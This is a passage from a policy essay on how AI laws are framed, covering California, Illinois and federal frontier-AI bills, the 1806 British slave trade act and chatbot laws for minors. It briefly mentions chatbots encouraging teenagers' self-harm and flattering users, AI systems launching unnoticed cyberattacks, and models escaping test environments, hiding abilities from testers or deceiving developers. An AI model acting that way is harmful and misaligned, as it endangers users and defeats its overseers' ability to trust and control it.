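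Another problem with a dollar threshold is that equally capable models can fall below it as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 would have covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. If the price of computing halved, a model that once cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million, and the law would no longer cover it.

An early version of SB 1047 partly addressed this by covering any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the threshold. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, reports that political pressure led legislators to remove that clause by the summer of 2024. Removing it made coverage easier to determine but made the threshold a worse guide to danger. Newsom then objected in his veto message that the bill would not cover "smaller, specialized models" that might prove just as dangerous.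 The removed clause was aimed at that gap.

Officials can also keep a threshold up to date. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise its threshold from 2027, while SB 53 only lets officials recommend changes to the legislature. Letting officials revise a threshold gives up some of the certainty that made a number attractive, and it moves the dispute from the legislature to an agency.

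Another answer is to regulate companies instead of models. A separate paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules based on training computation may quickly go out of date, and suggests focusing on the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems, as financial regulators already do with banks and insurers. The $500 million revenue test in the state laws partly follows this approach. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that SB 315 places most of its obligations on developers above that level. Revenue is easy to check and does not depend on how efficiently a developer trains its models. But a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and no revenue would avoid most of the duties.

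### Why the disclosure laws passed

The technical frame may have helped these laws pass, but the votes do not show whether it did. California's legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53, so the change of frame did not win its approval. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, and his objections to SB 1047 were about its content.

Wiener had also described SB 1047 as a kind of repair, saying it asked large developers to carry out safety tests they had already promised to do. Many of them opposed it anyway, since they had not agreed to let the attorney general sue them over the results. That suggests SB 53's weaker duties did more to reduce opposition than the way it was described.

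The Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53, recorded in the Assembly committee's analysis, is also weaker evidence than it looks. Senators voted in May 2025, when the bill protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, but Wiener didn't add the safety framework and incident reports until July. The New Republic describes the final law as the end of a years-long lobbying battle, which does not fit the silent process Jacob describes.

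Illinois comes closer to routine policy-making. The House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 on 27 May 2026, five days after the Senate approved it by 52 to 5, according to AnIntent (2026). By then two large states had adopted most of the text, so Illinois legislators could treat much of the bill as catching up. They also had many other AI bills to consider, and a tested template saves work when legislators cannot examine every bill closely. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced by states, of which 150 have become law. CSIS sees signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

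Company support probably mattered too. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed SB 315, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, while trade groups objected to its liability and standards provisions and feared its effect on open-source work. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53. Large developers already wrote safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one added little burden. They may also have preferred one template to many different state laws, or hoped a light rule would prevent a stricter one. Some of their employees may have thought the law was a good idea.

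In Illinois, the largest companies accepted an audit requirement that legislators in California and New York had removed under pressure from industry. That outcome partly supports a sceptic's view that legislators pass whatever those companies will accept, but it also shows that developers' positions can change. Sponsors who settle early for the weakest version may give up more than they need to.

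The frame seems to have had its clearest effect on people who usually distrust regulation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. He presents disclosure as a way to hold developers to their safety commitments. A conservative can accept that argument without believing that the government knows how to build a safe model, much as Idaho's Republicans could vote for transparency without agreeing that bail software was biased.

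Some supporters hope that disclosure will lead to stronger rules, but the repair argument becomes less convincing as the rules get stronger. A law that requires developers to publish a framework and hire outside testers would change little for a developer that already does both. All three of the main frontier AI bills in Congress would go further and let the government block a dangerous model. Such a law could not be said to codify existing practice, because companies have no established practice of waiting for official permission.

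## The security frame: the slave trade act of 1806 and AI as a security threat

A law that lets officials block a dangerous AI model is hard to present as a repair, but legislatures have long let governments impose restrictions on security grounds. Governments ban some weapons exports, keep some research secret and stop companies from trading with an enemy. Supporters of a restriction use a **security frame** when they argue that an enemy, a terrorist or a criminal will gain if the law stays as it is.

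The British Parliament accepted an argument of this kind in 1806, after failing for fifteen years to abolish the slave trade, and abolished the trade a year later. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017), written for opponents of animal farming, draws on this history to suggest that when moral advocacy falls short, campaigners should look for something like "an agreeable wartime law" that shrinks the industry indirectly.

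### A ban on supplying the enemy

The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords never agreed. In 1804 the Commons passed another bill by 69 to 36, but it also failed in the Lords, according to Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning*. The Commons itself rejected a bill in 1805. UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade* counts that as the eleventh failure in 15 years.

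James Stephen, a lawyer and William Wilberforce's brother-in-law, found another route. Spartacus Educational's *James Stephen* describes how he helped draft a government order of August 1805 that restricted slave imports into Dutch Guiana, which Britain had recently captured from an ally of France. The order let planters in captured colonies import at most three slaves a year for every hundred they already had. In 1806 Stephen gave the draft of a much wider bill to Lord Grenville, who had just become prime minister. Grenville and his foreign secretary, Charles James Fox, both wanted abolition.

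On 31 March 1806, the attorney general, Sir Arthur Piggott, asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill. *HC Deb 31 March 1806 vol 6 cc598-9*, in Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, summarises his case. He argued that British ships were carrying slaves to the Danish islands of St Croix and St Thomas, and that the slaves went on from there to French and Spanish colonies. Those colonies gave Britain's enemies sugar to sell and ships and sailors to fight with. Britain might also have to return captured colonies when the war ended, and any slaves its merchants had supplied to them would then enrich the enemy.

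Grenville told the Lords on 7 May that Britain should not help rival planters undersell its own. According to Hansard, the Earl of Moira went further in the same debate and treated slaves as a raw material. He said that no sensible country exported a raw material for foreigners to make into competing goods. His argument depended on regarding people as merchandise, the idea that abolitionists opposed.

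The slave trade bill became law on 23 May 1806. UK Parliament's *An Act to prevent the Importation of Slaves* opens by declaring it "expedient" to stop British subjects from supplying slaves to foreign territories, and gives no moral reason there. From 1 January 1807, nobody in British territory could carry slaves to a foreign colony or lend money to anyone who did. Offenders would lose their ships and pay £50 for each slave. An insurer who covered such a voyage would pay £500, and the policy would be void.

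Unlike California's SB 53, the 1806 Act had a severe remedy and a limited scope. Slave traders could still supply Britain's established colonies, such as Jamaica.

### How well the abolitionists hid their aim

Parliament's history of the Act credits Wilberforce and his allies with a clever strategy of appearing to pay the bill little attention. The bill passed its early stages without much notice, and its opponents understood its implications only by the third reading.

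The debates recorded in Hansard support only part of this story. Liverpool's slave traders had petitioned against the bill by 15 April, three days before its second reading. At that reading, General Gascoyne, a Liverpool MP, called the bill a scheme to abolish the trade indirectly because its supporters could not do it openly. On 25 April another speaker for Liverpool complained that the bill's supporters were "coming by a side wind on the planters". A general asked Wilberforce whether he meant to propose full abolition that session, and Hansard records that Wilberforce ignored the question.

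Some members did overlook the bill's significance. The cotton manufacturer Sir Robert Peel told the Commons on 1 May that he "took shame to himself" for missing its earlier stages because he had not known how harmful it was. The House passed the bill that day by 35 to 13. Peel then organised a petition from Manchester manufacturers and merchants, which reached the Lords on 13 May, as UK Parliament's *Petition from Manufacturers and Merchants of Manchester* recounts.

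Ministers were more open than Wilberforce about their opposition to the slave trade. Piggott introduced the bill as one in which "humanity and sound policy were united", and Grenville called the trade cruel and unjust when he moved the second reading in the Lords. According to Hansard, Fox said on 1 May that he did not expect the bill to end the trade gradually, but that he would be "ten times more enamoured of it" if it did. He feared that the trade's defenders would later cite the new restriction as a reason to go no further.

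At the third reading on 16 May, peers discussed the charge that the bill disguised its purpose. The Bishop of St Asaph said he would attack the trade "by open hostility, or secret stratagem". Grenville answered that justice and humanity needed no disguise. Hansard records that the Lords passed the bill by 43 to 18.

Wilberforce's silence may have been concealment, but the ministers mostly relied on emphasis and alteration. They based their case on the war, drafted a bill to match it, and admitted that they wanted more. Their opponents knew this but still lost.

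The wartime argument helped because it divided those opponents. The Earl of Westmorland blamed the idea of abolition on "atheists, enthusiasts, jacobins", but he accepted the ban on supplying captured colonies. Planters in Britain's older islands also competed with the colonies that would lose their supply of labour. Sir William Young called the bill a boon to West India merchants, and Lord Holland said that every planter he had spoken to favoured it. Lord Sheffield, who opposed it, thought it partly a favour to the old settlements at the expense of the new. An ordinary abolition bill could not have won over those planters, however it was presented, because it would have cut off their own supply too.

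### How much of the trade it stopped

The Duke of Clarence, a son of George III and the slave traders' leading defender in the Lords, said the bill would remove nearly two-thirds of the trade. By his figures, merchants re-exported more than 22,000 of about 38,000 slaves from British islands to foreign colonies, which is closer to 58%.

Later estimates are higher. Discovering Bristol puts the share at between two-thirds and three-quarters. Morgan (2010), in *Ending the Slave Trade*, puts it at about three-quarters, and Spartacus Educational at more than three-quarters. Clarence counted slaves who passed through British islands, so he may have left out those British ships took directly to foreign ports. On any of these estimates, the Act banned most of the British trade.

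### From 1806 to 1807

Eighteen days after the Act became law, Fox asked the Commons to declare the whole slave trade "contrary to the principles of justice, humanity, and sound policy" and to promise to abolish it. He said he had hoped to do this earlier in the session, but his colleagues wanted the foreign trade bill to pass first. Members approved his motion by 114 to 15, according to Hansard. In July Parliament also barred new ships from entering the trade, and Grenville openly defended the measure as a step towards abolition.

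Grenville introduced the full abolition bill himself in January 1807. The Lords gave it a second reading by 100 to 34, and on 23 February the Commons supported it by 283 to 16. The bill received royal assent on 25 March.

Morgan thinks the final law depended heavily on the Act of 1806, which could have helped it in several ways. Discovering Bristol suggests that people believed abolition had already begun, so few resisted the last step. Merchants also had less left to defend. However, the 1806 ban had been in force for less than eight weeks when the Commons voted, so it had hardly had time to ruin anyone. If it had weakened the traders by then, it was mainly by changing their expectations.

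The Commons vote of June 1806 makes it seem less likely that the wartime frame changed minds there. Members who had just passed a security measure supported an openly moral resolution by an even larger margin, and the Commons had already passed an abolition bill in 1804. The frame may have mattered more in the Lords, where abolition had repeatedly failed. But even there, full abolition won about 75% of the votes in 1807, compared with about 70% for the restricted bill in 1806. Grenville may have needed the first vote to show hesitant peers that he could win the second, but the vote totals can't confirm this.

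### Other reasons Parliament changed its mind

William Pitt, who died in January 1806, had spoken for abolition but never made it his government's policy. The new government of Grenville and Fox did. Government support therefore came at the same time as the wartime frame, and either could explain the success of the 1806 bill. Government support probably explains more of the 1807 vote, since by then ministers had stopped using the war as an argument.

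Ireland's union with Britain brought 100 Irish members into the Commons from 1801. *Parliamentary lobbying*, an account of the campaign, reports that most favoured abolition. They may have helped pass the 1804 bill, but they were also there when the Commons rejected the next one in 1805, and abolition would have won easily in 1807 without them.

The war had hurt the abolitionists in the 1790s, because their opponents could associate them with the French Revolution and with the slave uprising in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony. Morgan describes how this reversed after 1802. Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies, which made opposing it seem patriotic. Saint-Domingue became independent as Haiti in 1804, so France was less able to benefit if Britain withdrew from the trade. By 1807 the French navy was at its smallest. More of the security argument was true in 1806 than ten years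 earlier, so it was easier to make.

In *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, Jones (1998) credits an increasingly vocal public with ending British slavery over fifty years. In 1805 the London abolition committee sent Thomas Clarkson around the country to prepare new petitions. The foreign trade bill became a focus for them, which suggests it was hardly a secret. The petitions may have persuaded members of Parliament to act while the war gave them a reason to start with this part of the trade.

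Advocates who copy only the disguise would therefore miss much of what helped the abolitionists, who also had a sympathetic government, a divided opposition and a public campaign that kept the moral case alive. Anthis and Anthis similarly advise campaigners to use arguments from self-interest if they are sound but to keep the focus on morality.

### From AI safety to AI security

Two governments moved their AI testing bodies towards the security frame in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and kept its technical staff and its research on loss of control.

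The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), kept its voluntary agreements with developers, and continued to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It lost its emphasis on public safety and individual rights. Its new tasks included examining foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that might burden American companies.

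Both changes went beyond the name, and how much supporters lost depended on their aims. Those who mainly feared that AI would help to make a biological weapon lost little in either country, while those who wanted the government to test for racial bias lost a good deal. Those worried about loss of control did better in Britain, where the government treated that danger as part of security.

### Three security bills in Congress

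Members of Congress proposed several AI bills in 2026 that rely on security in different ways. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes three of them. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, adds detail on the second.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
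| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Require audits and assessments according to a company's revenue and resources; create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license outside assessors | Introduced in July 2026; a revised version was before Congress in early December |
| Klobuchar's AI safety bill | Klobuchar (D), working with Thune (R) and Cruz (R) | Require developers to test models with government experts, with a focus on nuclear and biological threats | A revision of a 2023 bill; still in draft in mid-September 2026 |
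| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Have NIST write guidelines for finding, tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced on 9 September 2026; not yet introduced in mid-September |

None of the three is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The FRONTIER Act uses the word "security" mainly to describe an official's job. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", which need not involve an enemy or a criminal. The sponsors so give a familiar title to a power that could also cover loss of control over an AI system. Much would depend on the expertise of the under secretary's staff.

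Amy Klobuchar's bill has a narrower focus, which may help to explain why Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped it would make progress. Cruz had shared posts questioning whether Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, was working with liberal-leaning groups. Coxon said the decision was his own. Cruz could distrust people who warn of human extinction and still want to keep AI from helping someone build a bomb.

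But Cruz made his comments in the same week as Coxon's warning, and he said on television that "this is scary stuff". Publicity about the broader danger may have made him more willing to support a bill on the narrower one. If so, people who spoke openly about extinction helped a bill that did not focus on it, much as petitions against the whole slave trade may have helped the bill of 1806.

Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act shows that a security bill can treat AI agents, as well as people, as potential intruders. They justified it by citing the Hugging Face incident as an example of AI systems launching cyberattacks without people noticing. The proposed controls resemble ordinary computer security, in which an organisation keeps track of who is on its network and what they are allowed to do. The remedy is weak, though, because NIST guidelines would not by themselves stop a developer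 from releasing anything. Two months later, the same sponsors proposed a much stronger power over releases in the American AI Security Act.

### The argument that restriction helps China

Once people judge a rule by its effect on a rival, the rule's opponents can use the same test. President Trump has said he supports kill switches and other steps to keep AI safe, but has also warned that burdensome regulation could make the United States lose the technology race. On this view, a developer that has to wait for permission loses time that its Chinese competitors do not. If China then builds the most capable systems first, it could gain a military advantage, and American rules would not affect how safely it used them.

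British opponents of abolition made nearly the same case. Hansard records that George Rose, a former minister, told the Commons in April 1806 that the Americans would take over any slave trade Britain gave up and would treat the slaves worse. In June, Lord Castlereagh warned against throwing "a source of wealth into the lap of our enemies". Others argued that slave ships trained sailors for the navy, and one speaker for Liverpool claimed that these sailors had fought at Trafalgar. *Royal Attitudes to the Atlantic Slave Trade and Abolition* (2023) finds that Clarence, too, tried to show that abolition was strategically foolish as well as economically harmful.

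Grenville answered on moral grounds that Britain should not do wrong to prevent others from doing it. He also argued that, in practice, no other country could take over the trade without Britain's permission because the Royal Navy controlled the Atlantic, and that most American states were hostile to the trade anyway. He was only partly right, because, as Morgan notes, the laws of 1807 ended mainly the northern part of the Atlantic slave trade, and the southern part grew stronger afterwards.

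For AI, the United States has no equivalent of the navy that Grenville relied on, although its export controls on advanced computer chips serve some of the same purpose. These controls fit the security frame more easily than safety tests do because, like the 1806 Act, they stop domestic firms from supplying a rival. A test before release restricts domestic firms' own work, as the abolition law of 1807 did, so its supporters have to show that the danger at home outweighs any advantage the rival gains.

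How much a rule would help China depends on what it delays. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's security bill, a review could last up to 60 days. For a company six months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor, that would be about a third of its lead in releasing products. But the company could keep training its next model during the review, so its technical lead might not shrink as much. A pause on training would set it back far more. The China argument is therefore stronger against a pause than against a short review, and weakest against a rule that requires companies to protect their model weights from theft, because such a rule would help preserve an American lead.

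Supporters of restriction can also dispute that building a system first counts as winning. If nobody knows how to control it, the country that builds it may be the first to suffer. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely, or who trusts an American company to manage the danger better than a Chinese one.

An agreement between the rivals would avoid much of the dispute. Lord Auckland told the Lords in 1806 that he had tried in 1788 to persuade the trading nations to give up the slave trade together, but that the French Revolution ended the attempt. The Commons asked the king to seek such an agreement the night it approved Fox's resolution, but Parliament abolished the British trade without waiting for one. In September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for urgent talks with China on AI safety limits and testing. Each government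 would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promises, and a hidden training run may be harder to detect than a slave ship.

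## The child-protection frame: chatbot laws for minors

Legislators who adopt a **child-protection frame** present a restriction on AI as a way to keep minors from harm. Many have done so. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year. Opponents of a security bill can argue that it will help China, but that argument has little force against a law that limits how long a 13-year-old may talk to a chatbot, because the limit doesn't slow AI training.

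The deaths of three teenagers figure in these debates. Juliana Peralta of Colorado was 13 when she died by suicide in 2023, after chatbots from the company Character.AI had drawn her into sexual conversations. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 and had a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, died in 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT, died in April 2025. All three families sued. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that Character.AI settled several cases in January 2026, that the Raines were still suing OpenAI in September, and that there are at least 75 lawsuits over harm from chatbots.

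Parents also make powerful witnesses. According to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*, Adam's father told Congress that ChatGPT had gone from homework helper to "a confidant, and then a suicide coach". A legislator would find it harder to dismiss a bereaved father's testimony as speculation than a warning about loss of control over AI, even if a court has yet to decide what caused the death.

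Existing law already fits the problem. Families can sue over a defective product or a failure to warn, and state attorneys general enforce consumer law. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. The letter called such replies "dark patterns", a consumer-law term for designs that manipulate people. It asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and a way to recall dangerous models. Advocates of frontier AI rules want much the same tools.

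### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, was the first state law on companion chatbots with specific protections for minors. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Early versions required outside audits, but legislators dropped that requirement after industry objected, according to *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a follow-up bill. Built In, a technology news site, reports that some child-safety advocates, including a national association of paediatricians, withdrew their support over the changes.

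Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. Newsom feared this would amount to a total ban for minors and promised to work on another bill.

OpenAI then joined Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind AB 1064, to propose the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a ballot measure that included independent audits. Other child-safety groups objected to an AI company writing its own rules, and the two sponsors halted the campaign. Legislators built on the proposal in SB 1119, which they named Adam's Law. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

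Under SB 1119, a company must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. By default, a child may chat for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious or discouraging a child from confiding in an adult.

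| | SB 243 (California, 2025) | SB 1119 (California, 2026) | GUARD Act (U.S. Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Suicide protocol; notice that the chatbot is AI; for known minors, break reminders and limits on sexual content | Age checks; risk assessments; default time limits; measures against a list of harmful conduct | No AI companions for minors; age verification; notice that a chatbot is neither human nor a licensed professional |
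| Outside audit | None | By January 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years | None in the sponsor's summary |
| Penalties | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; private suits for actual harm | Criminal penalties; civil suits by federal and state attorneys general |
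| Status | In force since January 2026; SB 1119 replaces its rules for known minors | Takes effect in January 2027, with most duties starting that July | Cleared committee in April 2026; no Senate vote scheduled as of June |

The fines under SB 1119 grow with the number of children affected. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million, whereas SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million per violation. But the text of SB 1119, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), appears to leave a gap, because it deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect in January 2027, six months before most of the new duties begin.

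Like SB 53, SB 1119 followed a veto, but its sponsors gave up less. Between July and the final vote, they dropped punitive damages, made the audits less frequent and removed a plan to let researchers study audit data. They kept the audits, the list of forbidden conduct and a family's right to sue. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

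The frame probably helped, but the companies also had other reasons to accept the bill. OpenAI faced the Raines' lawsuit and had already proposed audits in its ballot measure. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly supported SB 1119 on the day of the signing.

### The GUARD Act and the dispute over remedies

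Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote the Senate bill on testing frontier models, also wrote the GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions for minors, which is close to what Newsom refused to do. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to commit self-harm or violence, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) puts the maximum at $250,000 per offence.

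The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. More than 400 parents had written to urge a yes vote, and the mothers of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer attended, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. In June the bill was still waiting for a vote by the full Senate, according to *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026). It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

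Members of Congress agree more on whether children need protection than on what companies should have to do. Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz prefer to make AI companies build "family accounts" that parents control. In June the House passed the KIDS Act, a broader package on online safety, by 266 to 117. The lead sponsors of a rival Senate bill refused to support the package because it left out a **duty of care**, which would make platforms take reasonable care to prevent listed harms to minors. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, then blocked quick passage of the Senate bill because it included that duty.

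### The exemption from federal override

A state law on child safety is more likely than most state AI laws to survive a federal override. In his order creating the task force on state AI laws, President Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many of those laws, but not to propose overriding lawful state protections for children. The White House framework of March 2026 endorsed shielding minors from sexual content and encouragement to self-harm, according to Tulfo and Liu. The GUARD Act would also let states add their own protections.

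The exemption is not secure, because the order did not expressly stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, and Congress can ignore the president's instructions to his advisers. Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington State's chatbot law, told Tulfo and Liu that she feared a federal law might weaken what the states had done. In Axios' *AI+ Government*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media called a weak federal law that overrode the states "a nonstarter".

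Still, the exemption gives state legislators a reason to limit a chatbot bill to minors even if they would rather protect everyone. In March 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide, sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had also encouraged him to commit mass violence. A law limited to minors would not have covered him. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill from the privacy group EPIC, would cover adults too, but a state that adopted it could not be as confident that the exemption applied.

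### What Google's bills left out

Companies also have a reason to help draft laws that they expect to last. NPR reported in September 2026 that Google had helped shape chatbot bills around the country. In Colorado, a person with knowledge of the matter said that Google had worked on House Bill 26-1263 with a local non-profit, Healthier Colorado. A Republican legislator described being asked by a Google lobbyist to sponsor it. Both spoke anonymously. Juliana Peralta's mother, Cynthia Montoya, had expected to contribute to the bill but saw it only after it was introduced.

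The Colorado law excludes 12 categories of chatbot, including those inside search engines, for customer service or marketed for business productivity. Marjorie Connolly of Tech Oversight told NPR that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude could claim an exemption as tools designed mainly for developers or researchers, and that Gemini might qualify as part of a search engine. ChatGPT's claim looks weak because millions of people use it for ordinary conversation. Gemini's may be stronger where it appears on Google's search page.

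Sean Camacho, a Democratic sponsor, defended the exclusions, saying the bill was meant to stop chatbots from sexually grooming children or talking them into self-harm, and had to allow commercial uses such as insurance or advice on fixing a car. Some exclusions are reasonable, and California's definition also leaves out customer service and video game characters. But California committee staff believe the definition can cover ChatGPT and Gemini, and TechNet, an industry group, complained that it reached general-purpose systems.

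The Colorado law also requires only "technically feasible" measures against sexual content and emotional dependence. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who represented Montoya, objects that companies will decide what is feasible.

Similar bills appeared in Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that all except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, as Colorado's bill did, and that Google backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Arizona's child-safety rules would apply only to minors with accounts, so they would not protect a child who used a chatbot without one. The shared wording suggests coordination but does not prove that Google wrote every bill. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said that he had seen no model bill and that Google negotiated each provision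 separately.

### Speech and age checks

Civil-liberties groups worry even about bills that no company helped to write. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots because developers make expressive choices when designing the chatbots and users choose the words of their prompts. California's committee staff doubt that a model's output counts as human expression when nobody chose the particular words. They add that an adult who said most of the forbidden things to a child would probably face criminal or civil liability. Courts have barely begun to settle the First Amendment question.

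Vague rules may also make companies overcautious. A group representing start-ups objected to a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies in an early version of SB 1119. The final text covers praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", but a company still can't be sure how warmly its chatbot may praise a child's homework. The Chamber of Progress fears that the GUARD Act's broad definition of a chatbot could keep young people from using AI tutors and language-learning tools.

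Any rule for children also affects adults, because a company has to know which users are children. California tries to limit the intrusion on privacy by having a parent set a child's age on a phone or computer, which then sends each app only the user's age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult). This reveals less than an identity document would, but it depends on the parent setting up the device correctly. Bagchi argues there is no way to verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy.

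### Whether child-safety rules help or crowd out wider ones

California's child-safety audits may create a market for people who can inspect AI companies. Illinois's audits of frontier developers begin in 2028, and California's first child-safety audits of existing chatbots are due by 2029, so the same auditors could work on both. Until 2032, California exempts companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue, the same figure the state frontier laws use. SB 1119 lets a company reuse an audit or risk assessment from another law if it is similar enough. Legislators also wrote two versions of the audit section, one to take effect if AB 1405, a separate AI auditing bill, became law.

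Some auditing experience would carry over to frontier models, such as examining a company's internal records or checking whether safeguards weaken over a long conversation. But someone who can tell whether a chatbot flirts with a 13-year-old may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities from its testers. The full audit reports are also confidential once they reach the attorney general, so other experts would learn mostly from summaries.

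Child-safety bills could also use up legislators' time and willingness to act. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which wanted a stronger bill in Hawaii, told Transformer that weak laws would leave legislators feeling "like they did their job". Companies may encourage legislators to treat child safety and frontier AI as unrelated subjects. In its national plan, Google proposes a special regulator for frontier risks but leaves more familiar harms largely to existing law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*.

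So far, work on chatbot bills has not prevented work on frontier AI bills. California enacted SB 53 and SB 243 in the same year. Five months after the GUARD Act cleared committee, Hawley proposed making companies liable for recklessly designed AI agents that harm, for example, a hospital or a bank. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He did not know whether AI threatened humanity, but his argument did not depend on the answer. These examples can't show how many frontier bills legislators would have taken up if they had spent less time on chatbots. A count of committee hearings, like the one used to trace tobacco's move from a farming issue to a health issue, would be better evidence.

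Some campaigners work openly on both child protection and catastrophic AI risk. Encode, a youth-founded group, co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. It also supported SB 1119 and urged legislators to strengthen it, which would be an odd choice if it cared about children only as a way to get any AI law passed. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) describes another group whose goals include preventing catastrophic risk, designing technology that protects people and letting states pass their own laws. A campaigner may reasonably think that a company that cannot stop its chatbot from encouraging a child's suicide is also unready to control a more powerful system. In the chatbot debates, the accusation of using child protection as a disguise has come from Google's critics, including Connolly, who accused the industry of "dressing it up as protecting kids".

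## How a borrowed frame can bend a rule away from its purpose

A campaigner who fears loss of control over AI may argue in good faith for a rule on how chatbots treat 13-year-olds. If it passes, the rule will protect 13-year-olds but will not address her fear. This is a **distortion**, a difference between what a rule does and its underlying purpose, caused by the frame under which legislators passed it. Lobbying, haste and limits on a legislature's powers can also make a rule miss its purpose.

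### Four ways a rule can bend

Drafters who borrow a frame usually also borrow provisions from older laws of the same kind, including the definition of which cases the rule covers. For example, child-protection laws apply to people under 18, so a drafter who starts from one has to justify including adults.

A rule also needs a trigger, the event that brings a duty into force. Safety laws often require companies to report an accident once somebody has been hurt, and California's SB 53 mostly works the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under it require physical harm, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If a model escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's computers, the developer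 would often have no duty to report it to the state.

The frame also influences who applies the rule, and so which dangers they look for. Security officials and consumer lawyers, for example, may both miss a model that deceives its own developer.

Each frame also calls for a different kind of evidence. A toy inspector measures the lead in the paint, and a drug regulator requires clinical trials. A disclosure law may require only a published document, as Idaho's bail software law did.

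### The science charade

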